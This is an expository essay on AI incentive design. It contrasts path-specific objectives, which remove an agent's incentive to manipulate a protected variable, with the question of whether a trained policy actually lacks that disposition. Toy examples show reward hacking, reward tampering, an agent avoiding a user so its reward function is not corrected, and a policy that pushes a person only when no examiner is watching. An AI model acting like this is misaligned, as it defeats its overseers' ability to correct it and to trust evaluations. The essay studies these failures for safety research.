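# Removing an incentive from the training objective versus removing the disposition from the trained model

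## Objectives, policies and the routes an action can take to reward

In reinforcement learning, a designer defines a score, lets an AI system act, and adjusts the system so that it scores higher. The score can end up rewarding things the designer never meant to reward. For example, a system that recommends articles and gets a point per click can score well by finding articles its users already like, or by changing the users until they like whatever is easiest to predict. One remedy is to rewrite the score so that changing the users adds nothing to it. This changes the objective, meaning the score that training tries to raise, but the trained system, usually a neural network, may still have a disposition to change its users, meaning a tendency to do so wherever it is possible and useful.

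### Reward, policies and training

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the basic setting as a loop. An agent observes the state of its environment (the position of the pieces on a board, say) and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The loop repeats, often until a final state ends the episode. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. A policy can assign one action to each state, or it can give each action a probability in that state, written π(a | s).

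Adding up the rewards of an episode gives the return. Designers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In Murphy's example, γ = 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent takes 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it takes 17, which slightly favors faster routes. The objective J(π) is the average return of policy π over the randomness in both the environment and the policy. An optimal policy maximizes J.

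By that definition, the rewards and the workings of the environment determine which policies are optimal, regardless of training. A person can work out an optimal policy by hand in a very small environment, but nobody can in a large one. Designers of large systems therefore search for a good policy by trial and adjustment, and the trained policy is whatever the search ends with.

For neural networks the adjusting works on the weights, the strengths of the connections between the network's simple computing units. REINFORCE, one of the plainest algorithms of this kind, runs the current network through an episode and then changes its weights θ by the rule

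θ ← θ + η Σₖ γᵏ⁻¹ Gₖ ∇ log π(aₖ | sₖ)

Here η is a small step size and Gₖ is the return from step k onwards. The last factor is the direction to move the weights to make action aₖ more probable in state sₖ. So the update strongly raises the probability of an action followed by a high return and lowers the probability of one followed by a negative return, regardless of what produced the return.

It also works only on actions the agent has taken, in states it has reached. It does not directly reinforce or discourage a course of action the agent never takes. Because all states share the same weights, though, an adjustment for one state can change what the network does in others, including states the agent has never reached. Designers add some variety by making the agent act at random now and then, but no practical amount of this covers every situation in a large environment.

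Murphy explains that such methods provably converge to a local optimum for many common kinds of policy. A local optimum is a policy that no small adjustment would improve, but it may still be much worse than the best policy. The trained policy can therefore differ from the optimal one even when training works as intended.

### How a language model is made

Much of the experimental evidence on this subject comes from large language models, which go through several kinds of training in a fairly fixed order. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of over 100 independent experts, sets out the stages. Developers first collect and filter an immense body of text. In pretraining, the network then learns from billions or trillions of examples. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, gives the objective for this stage as

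J = E[ Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ]

where each xₜ is a token, a word or piece of a word. In other words, the network scores well by giving high probability to whatever token comes next in the text. The product is a base model. It has broad knowledge of the world but, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) remarks, it is generally not yet fit for practical use.

Post-training adapts the pretrained model. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training on chosen examples, typically instructions paired with good responses, and the model learns to produce similar responses. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model writes an answer or works through a task, a grader (a person, a program or another model) assigns a score, and the developers adjust the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Scores for general helpfulness usually derive from human preferences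 between answers, while a program can often check results in mathematics and code directly. In the vocabulary above, the model is the policy, the text so far is the state, and the next token is the action.

Training stages are less distinct in practice than on paper, since developers typically alternate between post-training techniques and tests until the model meets their specifications. Still, a language model already has habits from earlier stages with other objectives before reinforcement learning begins, and changing the reward does not change those earlier objectives.

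### Reward hacking and distribution shift

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designer did not want. In the standard example, which Murphy credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an agent rewarded for the number of paperclips it makes turns the whole world into a paperclip factory because nobody specified any constraints. Real cases are smaller, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more often find loopholes in developers' evaluations. In reward hacking, the policy does well by the objective as written, and the fault lies in the objective.

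The obvious repair is to write a better objective, which sometimes works. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) addresses cases where it doesn't. To reward a recommender for giving its users the right preferences, someone would have to specify which preferences are right, which may be impossible and may be improper even to attempt. The paper calls a part of the environment "delicate" when it is both hard to specify a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. A user's political beliefs are a likely example. A plainer name is "protected variable", meaning a variable the agent should not use as a means to reward.

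A policy can also go wrong under a good objective. Distribution shift is any difference between the situations an agent met in training and those it meets later. Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, point out that such a shift often changes only a few of the mechanisms that produce the data. Their example is a game-playing agent whose reward depends on a coin. When the coin moves to a new position, the trained policy fails. The coin's position had always mattered to the reward, but this could not be seen in the training data because the two had never varied together. So a policy that ignored the coin could score as well in training as one that looked for it.

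### Causal diagrams and routes

The recommender can earn clicks by serving its users' tastes or by changing them, and the score alone is not enough to tell which it did. To distinguish the two, researchers must specify the variables through which its actions led to clicks, which they do with causal diagrams.

In such a diagram each variable is a point, and an arrow from A to B means that if someone changed A from outside while the other variables stayed fixed, B would change. *Causality A Brief Introduction*, by Hammond, Everitt, Richens and colleagues, explains this with a lawn. The sprinkler is on 30% of the time. When it is on, the grass always turns green, and when it is off, the grass turns green 30% of the time, so overall the grass is green 51% of the time. Someone who sees green grass should raise their estimate that the sprinkler was on from 30% to about 59%. But someone who *paints*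 the grass green learns nothing about the sprinkler, so their estimate should stay at 30%. Switching the sprinkler on raises the chance of green grass from 51% to 100%. The arrow therefore runs only from sprinkler to grass, even though the two are correlated.

Tom Everitt and colleagues adapt these diagrams to agents in *Agent Incentives* (2021). A causal influence diagram has decision nodes for the agent's actions, utility nodes for its rewards, and ordinary nodes for everything else. By convention, decisions are rectangles, utilities are diamonds, and dashed arrows into a decision show what the agent can observe before it acts. The diagram doesn't specify how the agent decides. Once a policy specifies this, the diagram describes an ordinary chain of causes and effects.

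A route is a causal path from an action, through some variable in the world, to reward. On the diagram one finds it by following the arrows. Farquhar and colleagues use a simulated recommender in which the chance of a click depends on the article shown and on the user's current taste for that type of article. Three things happen in the simulation that bear on reward:

- Showing an article the user already likes tends to produce a click at once.
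- A user who clicks becomes more loyal and turns up more often, which brings later clicks.
- Showing any type of article makes users more interested in that type, which also brings later clicks.

Farquhar and colleagues treat loyalty as something a service may influence, since it can properly earn loyalty by being good, but they treat preferences as delicate. That choice is a moral judgement that someone has to make before the analysis can start, because the arrows in the diagram don't determine it. Someone also has to choose the variables, and Farquhar and colleagues admit that in real settings it is often unclear how to divide the world into nodes. For example, a diagram with no node for the user's mood will not show a route to reward that passes through mood.

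### The barging world

The running example from here on is the simplest case in the same paper, which has only three actions. An agent earns reward by reaching an ice cream, and earns more if it hasn't melted. The ice cream melts before the agent can arrive by the long way round, so that route earns little. The short way earns more, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent can barge them into the river.

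| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | pays 1; episode ends | pays 1; episode ends |
| Take the short way | nothing happens | pays 10; episode ends |
| Barge | person goes into the river; pays 0 | nothing happens |

The protected variable is the person's position. The long way leads to reward without affecting it, whereas barging leads to reward only by changing it, because the person's position determines whether the short way leads to reward.

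This world is small enough to solve by hand. If the person is already in the river, the short way gives a reward of 10 and the long way gives 1, so the best the agent can do is 10. If the person is still on the path, the long way gives 1, trying the short way changes nothing, and barging gives 0 but leads to the situation worth 10. The optimal policy is therefore to barge and then take the short way, for a total of 10 rather than 1. Discounting hardly changes this. The 10 arrives one step later than the 1 would have, so barging is still optimal for any discount factor above 0.1.

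Barging itself earns no reward anywhere in the table. The objective makes it worthwhile only as a means, and training by trial and adjustment can easily pick this up. Suppose an untrained policy chooses among the three actions at random. Once it has barged, it is equally likely to end the episode by the short way or the long way, so it earns 5.5 on average, against 1 for going the long way at the start. REINFORCE credits barging with everything that comes after it, so training tends to favour it from the first rounds. How strongly depends on what the policy does after barging. If it takes the short way with probability q once the path is clear, and otherwise the long way, then barging is worth 1 + 9q. For a policy that never takes the cleared path, barging is worth no more than going the long way at the start, so training would not favour it.

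A designer could penalize the agent for barging. Farquhar and colleagues consider a penalty of 11, which lowers the total to −1 for barging and then taking the short way, making the long way the best choice. They grant that this would work here. It works because everyone can see what the offence is and roughly how bad it is, but neither is clear when the protected variable is a person's political opinions. They instead propose changing which effects of an action the score counts, so that the agent gains nothing from moving the person.

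After such a change the river is still there, and the agent can still physically push. The analysis of the new score is about the policies that are optimal for it. Carey and colleagues similarly distinguish auditing a fixed model for fairness from evaluating a training procedure, and for the procedure they ask what *every* optimal policy would do. Everitt, Fox and colleagues write in *Incentives from a Causal Perspective* that this approach is appealing partly because incentives capture some of the key forces on an agent's behaviour without requiring anyone to fully understand its inner workings. But the agent that acts in the world is one particular trained network, and its inner workings affect what it does. If a designer changes the score so that barging gains nothing, what do we know about the agent that training produces?

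## What it means for an objective to contain no incentive to use a route

Removing the person from the reward function would not remove the agent's reason to push them, since pushing is only a means to the reward. Farquhar and colleagues point out that even a reward that never mentions the protected variable can give the agent a reason to change it, as long as the variable affects something else that is rewarded. So the designer needs an exact definition of what makes a variable useful to an agent, and a way to change the reward so that the variable stops being useful.

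### The instrumental control incentive

The definition of an instrumental control incentive comes from *Agent Incentives*, and Everitt and colleagues explain it with a thought experiment in *Incentives from a Causal Perspective*. Suppose the agent's decision came in two copies, one that affects the world only through a variable X and one that affects it in every other way. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if the first copy affects the agent's utility (its total reward).

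*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) describes a lecturer who wants good test results and must decide whether to put a lecture online. Putting it online affects the results directly, and indirectly by changing how many students attend. To isolate the indirect effect, we suppose that the lecture stays offline but attendance is what it would have been with the lecture online. If this changes the test results, the lecturer has an instrumental control incentive on attendance. The lecturer has no such incentive on student illness, which also affects the results, because the decision doesn't affect who falls ill.

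In symbols, the incentive exists when

E[ U(X(d)) | o ] ≠ E[ U | o ]

Here o is what the agent observes before deciding, and U is its utility. X(d) is the value X would have taken if the decision had been d. U(X(d)) is the utility when the agent decides as it actually does but X takes the value X(d) instead of its actual value. Both averages assume that the agent follows an optimal policy. An incentive exists only if every optimal policy has some observation o and some alternative decision d for which the two averages differ.

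In the barging world, the optimal agent barges and then takes the short way, so the right-hand side is 10. Let d be the long way, which would have left the person on the path. Now suppose the agent barges as before, but the person stays on the path at every later step. Barging yields 0 and taking the short way does nothing, so the left-hand side is 0. The two sides differ, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the person's position.

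A designer can often rule out an incentive from the diagram alone, without the numbers needed to work it out by hand. *Agent Incentives* proves that a diagram with a single decision allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to utility. The proof that this path is necessary is short. If no path runs from the decision to X, then X(d) is the same as X, and substituting one for the other changes nothing. If no path runs from X to utility, X can take any value without affecting utility. In both cases the two sides are equal, so there is no incentive.

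When the path exists, at least one environment with that diagram contains the incentive, but the designer's own environment may not, because an arrow marks only a possible influence. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses diagrams only to show that an instrumental goal is absent, never that one is present. Diagrams also don't show how strong an incentive is.

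*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) derives the same criterion for a formal definition of intention, and *MONA* (2025) applies it to a training method that leaves no control incentive over states and rewards after the current step.

### Scoring an action without one of its effects

The designer of the barging world can delete the arrow from the agent's action to the person's position in the calculation that produces the score, but not in the world itself, because the agent can push the person. Farquhar and colleagues remove the arrow from the calculation with a path-specific objective, which counts an action's effect on reward only along paths that avoid the protected variable. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override, still treats this as the way to remove an unwanted control incentive.

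The calculation goes as follows:

1. Choose a default action, such as setting off the long way.
2. Work out what values the protected variable would take at each later step if the agent took the default action.
3. Score the candidate action in the usual way, but wherever the protected variable would affect anything, use the values from step 2 instead of the real ones.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that this amounts to the formula below, where PSO(a) is the path-specific objective for action a:

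PSO(a) = U(a, π, Z(ā), ε) − c

- a is the candidate action and ā the default action.
- π is the policy that the agent expects to follow at later steps. Fixing it turns a problem with many decisions into a problem with one, which the definition of the incentive requires.
- Z(ā) is the list of values that the protected variable Z would take after the default action.
- ε stands for every chance event in the environment. It is the same for the candidate and the default, so luck can't account for a difference between them.
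- c is the utility of the default action. It is the same for every candidate, so it has no effect on which one scores highest.

In the diagram, the substitution removes every arrow from the agent's actions and the rest of the environment into the later values of Z, but keeps the arrows out of Z. No directed path then runs from the action to Z, so none runs from the action through Z to reward, and the criterion rules out the incentive.

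### The barging world again

Suppose the person is on the path and the designer holds their position at "path" for all later steps. Leaving out the constant c, the plans score as follows:

| Plan | Ordinary score | Score with the position held at "path" |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Keep trying the short way | 0 | 0 |
| Barge, then take the short way | 10 | 0 |

The last row is the one that changes. The short way pays 10 only when the person is in the river, and in the altered calculation the person is never there, regardless of whether the agent has pushed them. The short way after a push therefore scores zero, and the best plan is the long way. (Without discounting, an agent that wastes a step before going the long way also totals 1. Any discount factor below 1 breaks that tie.)

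Now suppose the person falls into the river without the agent's help. At its next decision, the agent observes that the person is in the river, and the designer's calculation holds the person's position at its current value, "river". The short way scores 10 and the long way scores 1, so the agent takes the short way.

An agent with no incentive to control a variable can therefore still respond to it. The agent's best action depends on where the person is, but it gains nothing from putting them there. Farquhar and colleagues also consider an agent that acts at random 10% of the time, so it occasionally barges by accident and then deliberately takes the cleared path. It averages 1.43 on the ordinary score. With a penalty of 11 for barging, it averages 0.9, and an agent that refused to use the cleared path would do worse, because it would incur the same penalties for accidents without benefiting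 from the path.

The altered score also gives the agent no reason to keep the variable constant. An agent rewarded for keeping the person on the path would have a reason to stop them from going for a swim, but the path-specific objective rewards neither preventing the swim nor causing it.

### Choosing the values to substitute

Holding the variable at its current value is the simplest choice. It works when the designer can observe the value and expects it to change little. But suppose the person is about to step off the path of their own accord. With the position held at "path", the agent would immediately take the long way, although it could have had the cold ice cream by waiting a moment.

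A baseline rule for the state handles this better. The designer specifies how the protected variable tends to change on its own, and the calculation uses those values. If the rule predicts the person will move on, waiting scores well and the agent waits.

Farquhar and colleagues consider a baseline policy the most principled choice. The designer picks a policy they trust, simulates how the protected variable would evolve if the agent followed it, and substitutes the result. This requires a good simulation of the whole system and a sensible policy. If the designer chose barging as the default, the simulated person would be in the river at the next step whatever the agent actually did. Walking up to the person and trying again would then appear to be worth 10, the same as pushing them. The agent would have no reason to prefer the push, but it might stand there indefinitely, waiting for the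 path to clear.

Even this bad default removes the control incentive, because the substituted values only need to be independent of the agent's action and its consequences. They don't need to be realistic. If the designer instead substituted the values that result from the agent's real behaviour, the calculation would give the ordinary score again, and the incentive to barge would return.

### Why experiments are not enough

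Realistic values still matter if the agent is to be useful, but they are hard to get. The score combines the effects of the agent taking the candidate action with the protected variable behaving as if the agent had taken the default, and these never happen together. A designer can still work out the answer from ordinary experiments for effects over a single step, but generally not over several steps, even with unlimited data.

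Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, explain why with a medical example. AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS patients, can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers. All of these except the headaches directly affect survival. Suppose a researcher wants to know how AZT would affect survival if patients received antibiotics as though they had never taken AZT. Pneumonia then has to take two values at once, the one it has with AZT for its direct effect on survival and the one it has without AZT for its effect on the antibiotics.

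Avin and colleagues call such a variable a "recanting witness" because it has to take different values on different paths, like a witness who changes their story. The effect is unidentifiable if the action influences the witness along a path that counts, and the witness influences the outcome both along a path that counts and along one that doesn't. In the same question about painkillers, the effect is identifiable because headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

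Their proof rests on a small example, which can be restated using two populations of patients, each split equally among three hidden types. In the first population, one type shows a symptom only with treatment, and the other two show it only without. In the second, one type always shows it, one shows it only without treatment, and one never does. In both populations, two thirds of untreated patients and one third of treated patients have the symptom. Since no patient is both treated and untreated, a trial can measure only these rates and can't tell the populations apart. Yet treatment changes the outcome for everyone in the first population and for only a third of people in the second. A path-specific effect with a recanting witness can depend on this difference.

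The same problem arises when an agent acts over several steps. Its first action changes the rest of the environment, which then affects later rewards directly and also affects the protected variable. The calculation has to give the rest of the environment its real value for the rewards and its default value for the protected variable. Later theory has not removed this difficulty. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) avoids counterfactuals that mix two situations, and its results stay closely tied to those of the older approach except where there is a recanting witness.

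In a simulation, the designer controls the chance events, so they can run it once with the default action, record the protected variable, and then rerun it with the candidate action, keeping the chance events the same and holding the protected variable at its recorded values. No experiment on a real person allows this. The result is only as accurate as the simulator, but Farquhar and colleagues note that even inaccurate estimates remove the control incentive.

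### Earlier proposals with the same structure

Several earlier methods also substitute a value that the agent's action can't affect. They differ in which variable they protect and in where the substitute comes from.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to protect the mechanism that delivers feedback. The agent learns from approval, meaning a supervisor's rating of an action. Suppose the agent can press a button that raises the next rating. In ordinary training, the supervisor rates the action the agent has just taken, so pressing the button inflates the rating for pressing it.

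Under decoupled approval, the algorithm draws two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out one of them, and the supervisor rates the other, the query k. Only the rating of k goes into the update. The agent may still press the button, but the inflated rating then goes to an unrelated action. If δ(k) is the true rating and b the amount that the button adds, the average update is

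E[ (δ(k) + b) ∇ log π(k) ] = E[ δ(k) ∇ log π(k) ] + E[b] · E[ ∇ log π(k) ]

The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions always sum to 1, so raising one means lowering others. The button therefore has no effect on training on average. The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every possible query. If the button raised only the ratings of button-pressing, b would depend on k and the sum would not split in this way. Uesato and colleagues also tested the method in a 3D environment where tampering was possible. Standard algorithms learned to tamper, while agents trained with decoupled approval avoided it and still did their task well. In the terms of path-specific objectives, the baseline policy in decoupled approval is the agent's own policy, sampled a second time.

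*Agent Incentives* proposes a frozen preference model for recommenders. The designer trains a model of what users originally liked, then rewards the recommender for the clicks this model predicts, not the clicks it actually gets. Changing a real user's opinions doesn't change the model, so it doesn't increase the reward. But the model has to predict what the original user would click. If its training data came from users whom earlier posts had already changed, some of that influence would carry over into the reward. One fix is to train the model to predict the clicks each post would get if it were the only one on offer.

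Everitt, Hutter and colleagues analyse current-reward-function optimisation, in which the protected variable is the reward function. An agent that can edit its own reward function gains by making it return higher rewards. To prevent this, the method has the agent at step k evaluate every future state with the reward function it has at step k. This fixed-state substitution changes the score from Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ) to Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ), where Sₜ is the state at step t and Θ stands for the reward function's settings.

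Their example is a grid containing rocks and diamonds, two tiles that flip the settings for which objects are rewarded, and a user who corrects those settings when the agent walks by. The designer wants diamonds, but the initial settings reward rocks. An optimal agent with the ordinary score flips the settings so that both are rewarded, then collects both. Scoring its plans with the current reward function removes the reason to do this. But if the agent takes into account that a corrected reward function would change its later actions, it has a reason to prevent the correction, so it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it instead plans as though it will pursue the current settings even if they change, it has no reason to avoid the user. The user corrects the settings, and the agent collects diamonds.

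The second result still depends on assumptions about the diagram, including that the reward function has no direct effect on the rest of the world. If other agents could read the reward function, for instance, an agent might edit it to convince them that it would cooperate.

### What the proof covers

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a policy optimal for the path-specific objective is also optimal for the ordinary score in a modified environment where the agent's actions don't affect the protected variable. In that environment, no route from the agent's actions to reward runs through the variable, so the policy has no instrumental control incentive on it. The result applies to optimal policies and holds only if the designer's diagram is right.

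A diagram can mislead even when each arrow in it is correct. *Incentives from a Causal Perspective* gives the example of actor-critic training, in which one part of the system, the actor, chooses actions to get high scores from another part, the critic. In a diagram drawn for the actor alone, the path from its action to the critic's score does not pass through the state of the world, so the criterion shows no incentive to control that state. But training also adjusts the critic to predict the real reward, so the actor ends up behaving as if it were trying to control the state. The single-decision criterion is safe to use only when nothing else in the system adapts in this way.

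Even when the objective contains no control incentive, a model can still harm the protected variable as a side effect of pursuing something else.

The equality behind the criterion holds for every policy in the modified environment, including one that barges whenever someone is on the path. That policy gains nothing from the push when the person's position is held at "path", but in the real environment the push still puts the person in the river.

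## What it means for a trained policy to lack the disposition

Someone who trains an agent on the altered score and then watches it take the long way in a thousand episodes knows what it did in those episodes. But whether the agent is disposed to push people also depends on what it would do in other episodes, including ones that may never happen. Similarly, a glass in a cupboard is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if somebody did.

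### A probability over a named class of situations

For a policy π, one can write the disposition as a conditional probability:

D(π, C) = Pr( π uses the route | the situation comes from C )

C is a class of situations in which the route is open and useful, together with how often each situation occurs. The policy π lacks the disposition over C, at threshold t, if D(π, C) is below t.

In the barging world, pushing is "useful" when it would earn the agent more reward from the ice cream than leaving the person alone. The altered score can't define "useful" because pushing never gains anything under it. "Using the route" means pushing a person who is standing on the path, regardless of what the agent does next, because the push is the harm.

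Now suppose a sign shows the prize for reaching the ice cream while it is cold. Throughout training the sign reads 10. Two policies behave as follows:

| Situation | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Person on the path, prize 10 | long way | long way |
| Person in the river, any prize | short way | short way |
| Person on the path, prize 100 | long way | barge, then short way |

If the person is already in the river in a fraction f of training episodes, both policies average 10f + 1(1 − f) = 1 + 9f. Both take the same action on every input that occurs in training, so every episode unfolds the same way under either policy, and any score computed from those episodes is equal. This includes the ordinary score, the altered score, and a score with a penalty of a million for pushing.

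Whether policy B lacks the disposition depends on the class of situations and the threshold chosen for D. D is 0 over situations with a prize of 10 and 1 over situations with a prize of 100. If one situation in a thousand has a prize of 100 and the rest have a prize of 10, D is 0.001, so policy B lacks the disposition at a threshold of 1% but not at a threshold of 1 in 10,000.

In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird discuss a similar puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Don adds numbers in the normal way. Van follows a rule that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Their answers are identical until someone gives them a sum that includes a number of 57 or more. The natural reply is that even before then, they are disposed to answer 68 + 57 differently, Don with 125 and Van with 5.

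*On linking dispositions and conditionals* (Manley and Wasserman, 2008) proposes that a thing is disposed to break when dropped if it would break in a suitable proportion of the specific ways of dropping it. Its example is a sturdy concrete block that shatters only if it lands on one particular corner at exactly the right angle and with exactly the right force. Nobody would call the block fragile. By the same standard, policy B is not disposed to push people, provided that prizes of 100 are rare. This standard is sensible for concrete but less reassuring for an agent, because anyone who wanted the person in the river could cause the push by putting up a sign that reads 100.

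A difficulty with this proposal, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), is that nobody has a principled way to compare proportions among infinitely many cases. A designer can avoid this by choosing how to weight the cases, for instance by how often each is expected in use, but the claim then holds only for those weights.

Language models usually act at random to some degree. A policy that pushes with probability 1% in every situation has the same D as one that always pushes in 1% of situations and never in the rest. Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, notes that when responses are random, an account based on proportions of cases seems to need two thresholds, one for the proportion of cases and one for how probable the response must be in each. Vetter prefers to include the outcomes of chance events in the description of each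 case, which leaves a single proportion. For safety, it is worth keeping the proportion of situations separate from the probability of pushing in each, because repeating one test many times would expose the first policy, while the second would take many different tests to expose.

In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) estimate a system's position on a scale, such as its preference for red over blue, and mark each task with the range of positions that lead to success. They complain that most existing tests of tendencies instead give a single number that depends on the mix of situations in the test. For example, a system might have to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100, a slight preference for red makes it fail when the blue pot holds $101, but only a strong preference does when the blue pot holds $200. Positions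 estimated on one set of tasks predicted behaviour on others.

In the barging world, the scale could be the smallest prize for which a policy pushes. Training at a prize of 10 would then show only that the policy's threshold is above 10. But a policy need not have a threshold. Like the concrete block, it could push only when the prize is exactly 100, and a scale fitted to its other behaviour would miss that exception.

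### Capability, past use and protection

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes capability, what a system can do, from propensity, what it tends to do. Policies A and B have the same three actions, so both are capable of pushing. Handfield and Bird illustrate this distinction with a person who is capable of smoking but not disposed to.

A lack of ability can also be mistaken for a lack of the disposition. An agent that lunges at people and always misses leaves them all dry, but only because it is clumsy, and a better body or more training could change that. Whoever defines the disposition has to say whether attempts count. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues built easy tasks so that a wrong answer was more likely to reflect a tendency than a lack of skill.

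A policy's past behavior doesn't establish whether it has the disposition. Policy B has the disposition but has never pushed anyone, and an agent that pushed people thousands of times early in training may have since lost it, because each update changed its weights.

A policy that lacks the disposition to change a variable need not have a disposition to protect it, just as the altered score gives the agent no reason to prevent a swim. When the variable is people's preferences, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, often prefer that the policy not protect it, since people should be free to change their minds when they hear a good argument.

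### Masked, vanishing and imitated dispositions

The definition above is close to what philosophers call the simple conditional analysis, on which a thing is disposed to give a response to a stimulus if and only if it would give that response if exposed to the stimulus. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) rejects this analysis and credits C. B. Martin with refuting it. The counterexamples involve wires, glasses and poisons, but each has a parallel case involving a policy.

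A glass wrapped in packing material is as fragile as ever, but it wouldn't break if someone struck it, because the packing masks its fragility. *Antidotes all the way down?* (Bird 2004) calls such masks antidotes, because an antidote can stop a poison from killing without changing the poison. A filter can mask a policy's disposition in the same way. Suppose policy B runs behind a filter that replaces every "barge" command with "long way". At a prize of 100, the network still issues the "barge" command, but the filter prevents anyone from ending up in the river.

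Whether this agent has the disposition depends on whether the filter counts as part of the agent. Handfield and Bird use the example of a uranium pile with a fail-safe mechanism that drops boron rods into it when radiation rises. The uranium alone is disposed to melt down, but the whole system isn't. Similarly, the network alone is disposed to push, but the network and filter together are not. A safety claim about the filtered system therefore doesn't cover a copy of the network run without the filter.

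The case is harder if the filter is inside the network. Suppose further training leaves policy B's tendency to push in place but adds something later in the network that cancels it. Handfield and Bird argue that a thing with a permanent, built-in antidote lacks the disposition. After all, nobody describes a person who digests milk normally as lactose intolerant with a natural antidote. On Lewis's more permissive account, a glass with a built-in mechanism that removes its fragility when it is struck is both disposed to break and disposed not to break.

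Both views can lead to the same prediction about what the intact network will do at a prize of 100. The difference matters when later training might damage the part that does the cancelling. A designer worried about this can include the retrained versions of the network in the class C and ask about them directly.

Bird's argument about poisons is a reason not to define the disposition as whatever the policy would do if nothing interfered. Nobody can list every possible antidote, and identifying antidotes takes knowledge of how the poison works, which people usually lack.

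A disposition can also vanish when someone tests for it. Martin's example is a live wire attached to a device that cuts the current as soon as a conductor touches the wire, so the wire is live only until someone tests it. The same could happen to a policy if a monitoring program watched for prizes of 100 and, when one appeared, replaced policy B's weights with policy A's. If the agent needed a few steps to reach the person, the swap would happen before it got there. The agent would then take the long way in every test with a prize of 100, although the network in place before each test was policy B.

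Lewis repairs the analysis by referring to the thing's intrinsic properties, which it has regardless of its surroundings. The thing is disposed to respond if it has some intrinsic property such that, if it underwent the stimulus and kept that property for long enough, the stimulus and the property would together cause the response. In a neural network that property is the weights, which a tester can hold fixed by copying them and testing the copy, whereas the molecular structure of glass is hard to hold fixed. The repair doesn't deal with masks, since the wrapped glass keeps its structure and still survives the blow.

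Suppose policy B recognises tests and pushes at a prize of 100 only when no examiner is on the riverbank. Its weights don't change when the examiner arrives, so holding them fixed doesn't reveal the disposition. Policy B has the disposition only in unexamined situations, so results from examined situations alone would make it look like policy A.

Finally, behaviour can imitate a disposition. Handfield and Bird describe an iron pot with a grenade attached that goes off when the pot is struck. The pot breaks, but it was never fragile. Similarly, an agent in the barging world might take the long way but choose one of the three actions at random on a tenth of its steps. It pushes the person about 3% of the time, which meets the definition at a threshold of 1%, but it pushes just as often when the prize is 0.

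This suggests comparing the push rate where pushing is useful with the rate in matched situations where it is useless. For policy B, the difference in push rate between a prize of 100 and a prize of 0 is 1. For the random agent, it is zero. This difference shows whether usefulness affects pushing, but the person gets equally wet whether or not the push is useful, so a designer has reason to look at the push rates as well.

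In the recommender simulation, too, a policy without the disposition can appear to have it. Farquhar and colleagues found that users' preferences drifted even when the system chose articles at random, because the simulated users grow more interested in whatever they see. Drift alone therefore doesn't show that a recommender is disposed to change its users in order to get clicks.

An indirect method doesn't always make the behaviour an imitation of the disposition. Lewis notes that HIV kills by weakening the body's defences against other infections, but people still call it lethal. If a policy never touches the person but walks straight at them until they jump, the designer has to decide whether that counts as pushing.

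### From the objective to the policy

Suppose a designer trains on the altered score and wants to conclude that the resulting policy lacks the disposition over the situations it will meet in use. The argument needs these premises:

1. The causal diagram is right.
2. Training selects only by the written objective.
3. Training reaches an optimum.
4. Every optimum avoids the route.
5. Training covers the situations met later.
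6. Nothing else shaped the policy.

Premises 2 and 3 imply that the trained policy is an optimum of the written objective. Premises 1 and 4 imply that such an optimum avoids the route in training, and premise 5 extends this to later use. If all five held exactly, premise 6 would be redundant, because the policy would avoid the route whatever its history. Premise 6 is included because the others usually hold only roughly, and a policy's history can then determine behavior that the objective doesn't.

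Premise 2 can fail because a training procedure may reward things that aren't in the objective. Policy B can result when premise 5 fails. Premise 6 is doubtful for any language model, since pretraining shapes the model before the designer's objective applies. A false premise makes the argument unsound but doesn't show that the conclusion is false, since a training run could produce policy A even if all six premises failed.

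The premises about the diagram, the optima and the quality of the training can all be checked in the barging world by hand.

### A route missing from the diagram

Suppose the person on the path is holding an ice cream of their own. If the agent pushes them, they drop it, and the agent gets 5 for picking it up. The push now leads to reward through the dropped ice cream rather than the person's position, so holding the position at "path" doesn't remove the incentive to push. The long way scores 1, so the optimal policy pushes.

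A designer whose diagram left out the second ice cream could still correctly prove that there is no control incentive on the person's position, since the agent gains nothing from where the person ends up. How much the omission matters depends on how the designer calculates the score. The agent would be rewarded for picking up a second ice cream if the score used real outcomes for everything except the person's position, but not if the score came from a simulator that also left out the second ice cream.

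Other omissions from the diagram are harmless. For example, the diagram might have no node for fear even though the agent could frighten the person off the path. Holding the person's position fixed would block this causal route too, because fear helps the agent only by moving the person.

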